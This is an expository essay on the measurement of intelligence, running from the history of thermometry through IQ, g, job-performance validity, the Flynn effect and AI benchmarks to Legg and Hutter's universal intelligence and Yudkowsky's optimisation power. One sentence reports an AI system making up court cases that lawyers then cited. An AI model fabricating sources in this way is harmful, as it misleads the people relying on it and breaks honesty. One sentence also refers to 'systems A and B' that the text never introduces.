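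De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on another thermometer, by mixing water. If we mix equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, the true temperature of the mixture should be halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton disagreed and thought the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, thought it was lower. Checking the assumption would again require a thermometer.

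The physicist Ernst Mach later concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until we choose one as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that, in practice, scientists choose such standards partly on evidence and replace them when they find more accurate ones, which counts against treating them as mere conventions.

### How Regnault made the circle smaller

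In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question. A thermometer can't be showing the true temperature if another thermometer of the same type shows a different one under the same conditions. Regnault therefore built several thermometers of each type, varied details that should not matter, and checked whether they still agreed. Mercury failed this test because the readings depended on the glass. The table shows how many degrees each mercury thermometer read above (+) or below (−) an air thermometer, according to the figures in NYU's notes:

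| Air thermometer (°C) | Crystal glass | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

Two mercury thermometers that agreed in boiling water differed by 6.5 degrees at 350 °C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one containing air at about three-quarters of the other's pressure. They never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. But a thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 °C.

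The test needed no theory of heat, only the principle that a body has one temperature at a time. It did not prove that air expands evenly, since all air thermometers could be wrong in the same way. Regnault's method was also still partly circular, because he used mercury thermometers to find the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his apparatus. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result, and that mercury works well at such low temperatures.

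Agreement between different types of thermometer is further evidence that their readings are accurate. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two metals. All of them gave about −40 °C. None had been firmly established as reliable at that temperature, but it would be surprising if instruments based on air, alcohol and a pair of metals were all wrong by the same amount.

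### Kelvin's definition

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked alongside Regnault in Paris in 1845. Three years later Thomson wrote that the best existing scale was strictly only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because it still depended on a particular substance. He proposed to base an absolute scale on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. In the version he reached in 1854, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

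T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 joules of heat from a boiler and gives out 300 to its surroundings, the boiler's absolute temperature is 4/3 that of the surroundings, whatever the engine is made of. This also gives temperature ratios a meaning. Water at 60 °C is only about 10% hotter than water at 30 °C, not twice as hot, because the absolute temperatures are 333 and 303 kelvin.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule did experiments on real gases to connect the definition with gas thermometers. Later, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann related temperature to the average kinetic energy of particles, and since 2019 the kelvin has been defined in terms of the Boltzmann constant. Machin says that one of the best gas thermometers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory can take a week to measure a single temperature, so most laboratories use more convenient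 instruments calibrated at agreed fixed points. At moderate temperatures, these instruments are off by at most about 0.01 °C.

### Whether minds are like heat

This history shows that we can begin to measure a quantity before we define it. Galileo's thermoscope gave useful rankings about 250 years before Thomson's definition, and without the measurements made in between, Thomson would have had little to connect his definition to. In what Chang calls "epistemic iteration", scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

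Some psychologists expect psychological measurement to develop as temperature measurement did. Larroulet Philippi reports in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that they admit today's psychological scales only put people in order, but reply that no attribute in the history of science was "born quantitative". Sherry (2011) argues that thermometers became distinguishable from thermoscopes only around 1760, through the work of the chemist Joseph Black. If so, people had been reading numbers off thermometers for well over a century before they had good reason to think the numbers showed more than which things were hotter.

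Joel Michell accepts the history but does not think that, because temperature turned out to be a quantity, everything that comes in degrees will. The ancient physician Galen classified people by the degrees of hot and cold in their temperaments, and thermometer readings never confirmed his scheme.

Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes two tasks. The scientific task is to show that an attribute is a quantity, and the instrumental task is to build something that measures it. On Michell's account, psychologists skipped the scientific task and went straight to building tests. They could do so because they had adopted S. S. Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. The statistician Shalizi remarks in *Measurement in Psychology* that even social security numbers are measurements of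 people under this definition. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calls this omission of the scientific task a pathology of science, because psychologists then ignored the fact that they had never tested the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that psychologists do test the hypothesis, though only together with other assumptions. They had in mind statistical models such as Georg Rasch's, in which a person's chance p of answering a question correctly depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

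log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The model can be wrong, because it implies that the ratio between two people's odds of success is the same on every question. Suppose Ann gets easy questions right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and Ben gets them right 75% of the time (3 to 1). Ann's odds are three times Ben's. On harder questions that Ben gets right 25% of the time (1 to 3), Ann should therefore succeed 50% of the time (1 to 1). If she succeeds 80% of the time, the model is wrong about them.

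Michell (2004) answered that the measurements then depend entirely on an assumption about how people's errors are distributed. If nobody ever made a slip or a lucky guess, Ann would answer every question up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. Her answers would show her place in the order, but not the distances between places. It would be strange if we could measure those distances only because people make errors. The history of thermometry supports Michell on this point. De Luc's test of mercury also relied on another assumption, about how water heats, and his result convinced few people who doubted that assumption. Regnault made progress by finding a test that didn't need it.

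Michell also argues, more ambitiously, that mental abilities are the wrong kind of thing to be quantities. The step from easy to moderate mathematics questions requires different knowledge and strategies from the step from moderate to very hard ones, so, he argues, it makes no sense to ask which step is bigger. Larroulet Philippi replies that this treats mathematical ability as nothing more than a collection of skills. If it were, many pupils could not even be ranked, since each of two pupils may have skills the other lacks. But psychologists can instead suppose that ability is an underlying cause of the skills. Heat shows why Michell's argument is inconclusive. In the nineteenth century Jules Tannery pointed out that as an object in your hand gets hotter, the sensation of warmth eventually turns into pain, a different kind of feeling, but the temperature keeps rising through the same kind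 of degrees.

Temperature had a further advantage, because it is part of a physical theory that also covers the pressure of gases and how much work an engine can do. When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, so "hotter than" has a physical test that never ranks things in a circle. Contests between minds can produce circular rankings, as when A beats B at chess, B beats C, and C beats A. Regnault worked without that theory, so psychologists may not need one yet. But he was lucky that a single property was behind the behaviour of air, alcohol and mercury.

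Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a closer parallel to minds than heat is. Early scales of earthquake strength combined panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, much as a depression questionnaire combines symptoms. In 1935 Charles Richter instead treated magnitude as whatever caused the swing of a particular kind of seismometer, after correcting for distance and limiting the data to Southern California. This implied that stations in different places would give the same earthquake the same magnitude, which could be tested. The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability is one of the few in psychology to try something similar. It calculates the difficulty of a text from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words, so researchers can check whether a pupil gets the same score from easy texts as from hard ones.

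An intelligence scale as successful as temperature would need reference tasks that any laboratory could reproduce, and a stated law connecting ability with performance on them. Different sets of tasks would have to give the same person or machine the same value, and that value would have to predict achievements that were not on any test. Tests of reasoning might all agree with one another, and so might tests of learning speed, while the two kinds ranked the same machines differently. Both kinds would then meet Regnault's standard for a good scale, but we would have no reason to call what either one measures intelligence.

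Reference tasks for minds can also become less reliable once people know them, because someone who has seen the questions on a test can learn the answers. Fixed points for temperature don't have this problem, since knowing the temperature at which steam condenses doesn't change it.

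## Human intelligence tests

The psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon developed the first successful intelligence scale to decide which French schoolchildren belonged in special classes. Schools were about to open these classes for children who couldn't keep up. Binet (1905) described the scale in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*.

Binet called "intelligence" a vague word and did not try to define it fully. He decided that judgement, or practical good sense, mattered most, and mainly tested that. According to Minton's (1998) introduction to Binet's paper, Francis Galton had earlier tried to measure intelligence by how finely people's senses discriminate. Binet objected that Helen Keller was very intelligent despite being blind and deaf. He gave memory a minor role because a girl he was observing had a far better memory than his own but very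 poor judgement.

The tests ran from very easy to hard. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match to see whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a similar block of wood by sight. Binet compared psychologists who invented tests from theory alone to a man who colonises Algeria on a map in his dressing gown. He tried out many tests in hospitals and Paris schools and kept only those that worked.

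Binet did not think the scale measured intelligence the way a ruler measures a surface, because we cannot lay one person's intellectual qualities on top of another's. It gave only "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which he thought was enough in practice. In Stevens's terms, this is an ordinal scale. Binet also foresaw that people would try to manipulate the results. For example, parents who wanted free board and lodging at an institution for their child might teach the child to fail.

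### Extracting a general factor

Adding up the results of such different tests makes more sense if they have something in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had published evidence in 1904 that they do. He compared the marks of 33 boys at one school and found that those who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. The table shows some of his correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

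| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | .83 | .70 | .63 |
| French | .83 | – | .67 | .57 |
| Mathematics | .70 | .67 | – | .51 |
| Music | .63 | .57 | .51 | – |

Spearman proposed that each mark depends on one general ability, which he called g, and on another ability specific to the subject:

mark = loading × g + specific part.

The loading shows how strongly the subject depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. The loading of classics squared is therefore

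(.83 × .70) / .67 = .87,

which makes the loading .93. Dividing the other correlations in the first row by .93 gives loadings of .89 for French, .75 for mathematics and .68 for music.

We have used four of the six correlations, so the other two can test the theory. It predicts a correlation of about .60 between French and music, and Spearman found .57. It predicts .51 between mathematics and music, which is exactly what he found. The square of a subject's loading is the share of the variance in its marks that g accounts for. This share ranges from 87% for classics to 46% for music and averages 67%.

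This is a simple case of factor analysis, a family of methods that explain many correlations by a few underlying factors. The close fit was partly luck, since the sample was only 33 boys. Later psychologists found that some tests, such as two tests of verbal skill, correlate more strongly than g alone predicts. Many psychologists therefore now place several broad abilities between g and the individual tests. But the correlations between tests are nearly always positive. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores.

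### What an IQ number means

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", because it was originally a ratio. An eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 10/8 × 100 = 125. This doesn't work for adults, since the average fifty-year-old does not outperform the average twenty-five-year-old by a factor of two. Modern tests instead compare people with a reference sample of their own age:

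IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the person's score is above or below the sample's average. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and scores higher than about 98% of people.

An IQ therefore describes a person's position in a population. It makes no sense to say that someone with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. If the publisher had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as the publishers of some college admission tests have, the same two people would have scored 767 and 300, and the first would seem more than two and a half times as intelligent. Even the differences between scores depend partly on the method, because publishers adjust the scores to fit a bell curve.

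The rankings are quite consistent. If people take a good full-length test twice, the two sets of scores correlate at about .95. This implies a typical error of 15 × √(1 − .95), or about 3.4 points. We can't tell from scores of 103 and 100 which person would do better on another day. We need a gap of about nine points to be 95% confident. Different tests also give similar rankings. Krakauer cites a study in which the general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above .95. This resembles Regnault's test of thermometers, although the sets of tests could still share a bias, such as favouring people who are used to exams.

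### How well the scores predict job performance

Intelligence tests predict school results well, but exams resemble intelligence tests, so predicting job performance is a harder test of their value. For many years psychologists relied on a correlation of .51 between general mental ability and job performance, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) concluded that this ability predicts performance better than any other ability or trait, and better than experience.

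The correlations in the original studies were much lower than .51, which researchers reached by correcting for two problems. The first is that supervisors' ratings are an unreliable measure of how well someone works. The second, range restriction, occurs when an employer hires only high scorers. The employees' scores are then all similar, which hides part of the relationship. For the same reason, height may not predict success very well among professional basketball players, although it matters a great deal for becoming one.

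Suppose the observed correlation is .25 and the ratings have a reliability of .60. Correcting for the ratings' unreliability gives .25/√.60 = .32. If employees' scores are only two-thirds as spread out as applicants', the standard correction for range restriction has a larger effect, raising the correlation from .32 to .46.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that researchers had applied the second correction to studies that didn't need it. In about 80% of studies, the people tested already worked for the employer and had usually been chosen by other means, so their scores should vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Without the correction, the estimate fell from .51 to .31, and structured interviews became the best predictor of job performance, at .42.

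Newer data gave an even lower correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found a correlation of .16 before corrections and .22 after.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that Sackett's team had relied on an assumption they could have checked. Most of the older data came from a test by the United States Employment Service, whose manual gives the spread of scores in every sample. Employees' scores were in fact less varied than those of the working population. Applicants for a particular job are also less varied than the whole population, but only by about 10%, as Sackett had found in 1994. Allowing for this lowers the .46 in the example above only to .42. Ones and Viswesvaran also point out that studies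 of applicants and studies of existing employees find similar raw correlations, which would be surprising if range restriction affected only the studies of applicants.

*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* also objects that Sackett's team mixed simple and complex jobs, although ability matters more in complex ones. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, say that the new ranking of selection methods is misleading because it corrects only some figures for range restriction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports a correlation between mental ability and job performance of .49 when observers watch people carry out work tasks, but only .27 when supervisors rate them. Sackett's team reply that people try harder while someone is watching, so such tests show their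 best performance rather than their everyday performance.

The table shows what the estimates imply for two applicants chosen at random. The last column is the chance that the one with the higher test score will do the job better, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|
| *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* | .22 | 57% |
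| Sackett and colleagues | .31 | 60% |
| Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | 67% |
| Ones and Viswesvaran, professional and managerial jobs | .74 | 77% |

The critics are probably right that making no correction for range restriction is too cautious for the older data, but that doesn't explain why the raw correlations are so low in recent studies. Ones and Viswesvaran suggest that researchers may have stopped publishing studies that merely confirmed the old view, but they give no evidence. Six of Sackett's critics continued the dispute in 2025 with a joint paper, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues). All sides agree that the correlation is positive, so the tests predict something other than scores on other tests. But even on the most favourable estimate, the lower scorer of two people would do the job better almost a quarter of the time.

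### Three explanations of the same correlations

Psychologists still disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman thought a single ability, which he compared to mental energy, contributes to all of them. Arthur Jensen later suggested that this ability is the speed or efficiency of the brain.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind consists of a huge number of small, unrelated elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because they share some bonds. If one uses a fraction p of all bonds and the other a fraction q, the expected correlation is √(pq). For example, if Classics uses 87% of the bonds and French 79%, this gives √(.87 × .79) = .83, as in Spearman's data. If the fractions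 are the squares of Spearman's loadings, Thomson's theory predicts the same correlations as Spearman's for every pair of subjects, so no amount of such data can show which theory is right.

The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. On this view, abilities are unrelated at first but help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to read, and reading teaches the child more words. In a simple version with two abilities, x₁ and x₂,

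x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that each ability would reach alone and m is how much they help each other. Even if K₁ and K₂ are unrelated, the final abilities have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²), provided that K₁ and K₂ vary equally. When m is .3, the correlation is .55.

Some evidence counts against each theory. Thomson's theory suggests that similar tests should share many bonds and so correlate strongly, but repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards. Brain damage often harms one ability and spares the rest, which is hard to explain with Thomson's theory and no easier to explain if all abilities depend on a single one. Critics of mutualism point out that the tests with the highest loadings on g also tend to be the most heritable, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.

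An employer choosing between applicants can ignore this debate, because higher scorers tend to do better work whichever of the three theories is correct. But the theories disagree about what would make someone smarter. If there is a single ability, raising it should improve everything. If there are many bonds, training will help only with tasks that use the trained bonds. If mutualism is correct, teaching one skill early may gradually improve others. Engineers more often want to make a mind smarter than to choose between applicants, so the success of intelligence tests in hiring is less encouraging for them than it looks.

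### Gould's and Gardner's objections

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that psychologists had mistaken a statistical summary for a thing in the head. He also stressed that the same correlations can yield different factors. We can describe a place by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and south-east, and neither description is more correct. Similarly, we can describe a set of test scores by one general factor and several smaller ones, or by several factors of similar importance. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone took the second approach in 1938 and found seven "primary mental abilities" and no general factor.

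Defenders of g reply that Thurstone's seven abilities turned out to correlate with one another, so they also yield a general factor. They add that g can be useful without being a thing, just as a consumer price index is useful for tracking the cost of living. I think Gould was right that a factor doesn't prove there is a single property of the brain, and Thomson's bonds are a clear counterexample. But the scores still mean something, since different sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order, and that ranking predicts how they do at school and at work.

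Howard Gardner went further and claimed that people have several independent intelligences, including musical, spatial and bodily ones. The most direct reply is that many of them are not independent. In Spearman's school, marks in music correlated at .51 to .63 with marks in the three academic subjects shown above. Gardner answered that the usual tests all require language and logic, which makes different abilities look related. But IQ also correlates with reaction times, which take hardly any language or logic to measure. Critics also say that dancing and football are talents, not forms of intelligence, though this is only a disagreement about words. Gardner's theory is still a useful reminder that a high IQ doesn't show that someone can write a good tune.

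### Why scores from different generations are hard to compare

In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn reported that Americans' IQ scores had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Researchers have found similar gains in many other countries. The rise is easy to miss because publishers regularly test a new reference sample and reset the average to 100. By 1978 standards, the average American of 1932 would have scored about 86, lower than roughly 82% of the population. It is hard to believe that Americans in 1932 were so much less intelligent.

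To compare two generations, we need measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing in each group. Psychologists often describe a person's score on test i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ ξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the ability, λᵢ is the test's loading, αᵢ is the score to expect from someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and εᵢ is random error. Measurement invariance requires α and λ to be the same in both groups, so that people of equal ability can expect equal scores whichever group they belong to. (The full definition requires the errors to have the same distribution as well.)

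If general ability were the only thing that had risen, tests with similar loadings should have improved by similar amounts. In one Scottish sample, vocabulary had a loading of .83 and the similarities test, which asks what two things have in common, had a loading of .80. But among American children, similarities scores rose several times as much as vocabulary scores. People seem to have become better at particular kinds of abstract question, perhaps because schools and jobs began to demand them. In 2004, the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues checked five sets of data from different generations and found that measurement invariance failed.

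The test can still rank people of the same generation, such as two people born in 1960, because they grew up with roughly the same schools and puzzles. But if the meaning of a score can change within fifty years in one country, we should be cautious about using scores to compare a person with a machine.

### Giving human tests to machines

AI developers often publish their systems' results on human exams. For example, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared its marks on law and college admission exams with those of human candidates. Other researchers have given language models IQ tests. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores are not evidence of human-like intelligence. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot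 is dead.

Psychologists choose the questions and estimate the loadings by testing people, so nobody knows whether the same loadings hold for a machine. A machine's results can therefore be misleading. Personality tests, for example, often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both scores 4 and 2, an average of 3. Human averages are also close to 3, so the model seems to have a normal personality, although it gave the same answer each time.

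AI systems have their own general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 language models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI) and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac put the figure at about 66%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Both figures are higher than the usual one for people.

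Part of the reason is that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Similarly, if we tested children aged five to fifteen together, their shoe sizes would correlate with their arithmetic marks, because both increase with age. Spearman adjusted his pupils' marks for age to avoid this problem. Krakauer similarly analysed models from different periods separately. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, it accounted for only 64%, which Krakauer attributes to a new kind of model that specialises in reasoning. Four models are far too few to be sure. Even if their scores were random, the first factor would account for at least a third of the variance.

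A strong general factor among machines need not be the same as the human one, because language models learn from much the same text and their developers train them with the popular benchmarks in mind. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor may reflect little more than the computing power used in training. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, especially models trained on the same data, but they do not accept that the rankings can be used to compare a model with a person. The same doubt applies to any AGI score based on a list of abilities from human psychology.

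When a person does well on a test, we also rely on what we know about people. Someone who passes a bar exam is unlikely to make up court cases, so the exam doesn't need to check for this. An AI system can make them up, and a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that one had generated. Binet could also assume that a child who passed his hardest tests would pass the easiest, such as following a lighted match with their eyes or picking up a piece of chocolate. A chatbot can answer the hard questions on a modern IQ test, but it can't do either of these because it has no eyes or hands.

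## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it is not much use for judging a chess program or a dog. Some researchers have tried to write a formula that applies to any agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it. The best-known formula is a mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

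### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes every task as an exchange of signals between an agent and an environment. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is $1 or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

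An agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| E | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
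| V(π, μ) | the total reward we should expect agent π to collect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | the complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | the agent's "universal intelligence" |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit of complexity. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an IQ test, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligent people choose the simpler rule, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that usually rewards agents for doing the same.

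The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher, since it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. A learner that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

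Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank on their measure. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from human senses, so a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The top scorer also isn't always the best choice for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which scores highest but starts out knowing nothing about roads.

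### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose agents P and Q face only two environments. The table shows their expected rewards and their total scores under two sets of weights.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
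|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2125 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.3875 |

With the first weights, P scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.50 and ranks above Q, but the second weights put Q ahead. The first weights come from a machine on which the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 and 2 bits long, and the second from a machine on which they are 3 bits and 1 bit long. The ranking reverses even though the agents are the same, as it did for systems A and B under Model X and Model Y.

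Any reference machine can imitate any other by running a translation program first. By a well-known theorem, switching machines therefore changes complexities by at most the length of that program. A few hundred bits hardly matter when a long file's complexity is a million bits, but complexities are exponents in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. In the example above, changing one environment's complexity by two bits and the other's by one was enough to reverse the ranking.

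Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large it can be. Suppose an environment gives no reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. We can construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". The choice of machine also affects AIXI's behaviour, because AIXI uses the same kind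 of weights to choose its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a bad choice, AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

How agents rank depends entirely on the weights, because dominance alone cannot rank them. Leike and Hutter showed that no agent dominates another if we include all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one for the difference and punishes the other.

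Nobody would choose such a rigged machine, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how short a program they need to imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could require that the machine be able to imitate a standard one with a short program, but then we would have to choose the standard. Even that requirement would rule out little, because making the programs for all the ordinary environments about ten bits longer is enough to cut their weight to a thousandth of its usual value.

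*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights. It supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to weight them. Preferring simple explanations may well be intelligent, but that doesn't show that doing well in simple worlds should count for more than doing well in the complicated one we live in.

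### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even with an agreed machine, no computer could work out the score exactly, because no program can calculate the complexity K of every string of 0s and 1s. If one could, we could write a short program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, to find the shortest program for a string, we would have to try all the shorter ones, but some of these run forever, and there is no general method for telling which.

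Researchers have tried several approximations. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, asks for the next letter in sequences such as *a, d, g, j*. The test uses a different measure of complexity, which is computable because it also counts running time. Computing it can still take a lot of work. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

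Legg and Veness generated programs at random, used each one as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so the average gives simple environments more weight without any need to calculate their complexity. Their reference machine was a programming language with eight symbols, plus a command they added for random numbers. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, which left about 90% of them.

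Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs. An agent that acted at random scored zero by design, and more sophisticated learners scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest with 100,000 rounds in each environment, but it lost its lead with fewer rounds because it learns slowly. So the ranking also depends on how long the agents are allowed to learn. Small changes to the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, made little difference. This is mildly encouraging, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic design. Their main evidence that the test works is that it ranked the agents in the order they expected.

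In another test of this kind, Javier Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues put humans and a simple learning algorithm, which works by filling in a table, in small artificial environments. The humans did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms. Most of us would sooner doubt the test than accept that people are no more intelligent than this algorithm, which shows how much we still rely on our ordinary idea of intelligence when we judge a mathematical one.

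### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* measures what an agent achieves instead of averaging over imaginary worlds. We list all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as what actually happened:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

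Suppose a heating system has ten valves, each open or closed, and each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings gives the house a slightly different temperature. A controller designed to make the house as warm as possible chooses the eighth-warmest setting. Its optimisation power is log₂(1,024/8) = log₂ 128 = 7 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability that a randomly chosen setting would do at least as well.

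If the controller wanted the house as cold as possible, 1,017 of the 1,024 settings would be at least as good as this one, and the same valve positions would show only about 0.01 bits of optimisation. We therefore can't calculate optimisation power without knowing what the agent wants. We also can't assume that it wanted whatever it got, because any sequence of thirty coin tosses would then show 30 bits of optimisation, since only one of the 2³⁰ possible sequences is as good for someone who wanted exactly that one. Yudkowsky suggests attributing preferences to something only if this shortens our whole description of events. Describing a wish for one particular sequence of thirty tosses takes about 30 bits, so attributing that wish wouldn't make the description shorter.

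The result also depends on what we think would have happened without the controller. Counting settings assumes they would all have been equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, makes this assumption explicit as a default probability distribution over outcomes. If the house would have been at least this warm half the time without the controller, the controller has contributed one bit rather than seven.

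One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also helps people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as a number of bits in one domain. An intelligent agent therefore has to do well at many kinds of problem without using too many resources. Another objection was that the formula ignores how many attempts the agent made. A controller that tries all 1,024 settings and returns to the warmest gets the maximum of 10 bits without understanding anything about heating.

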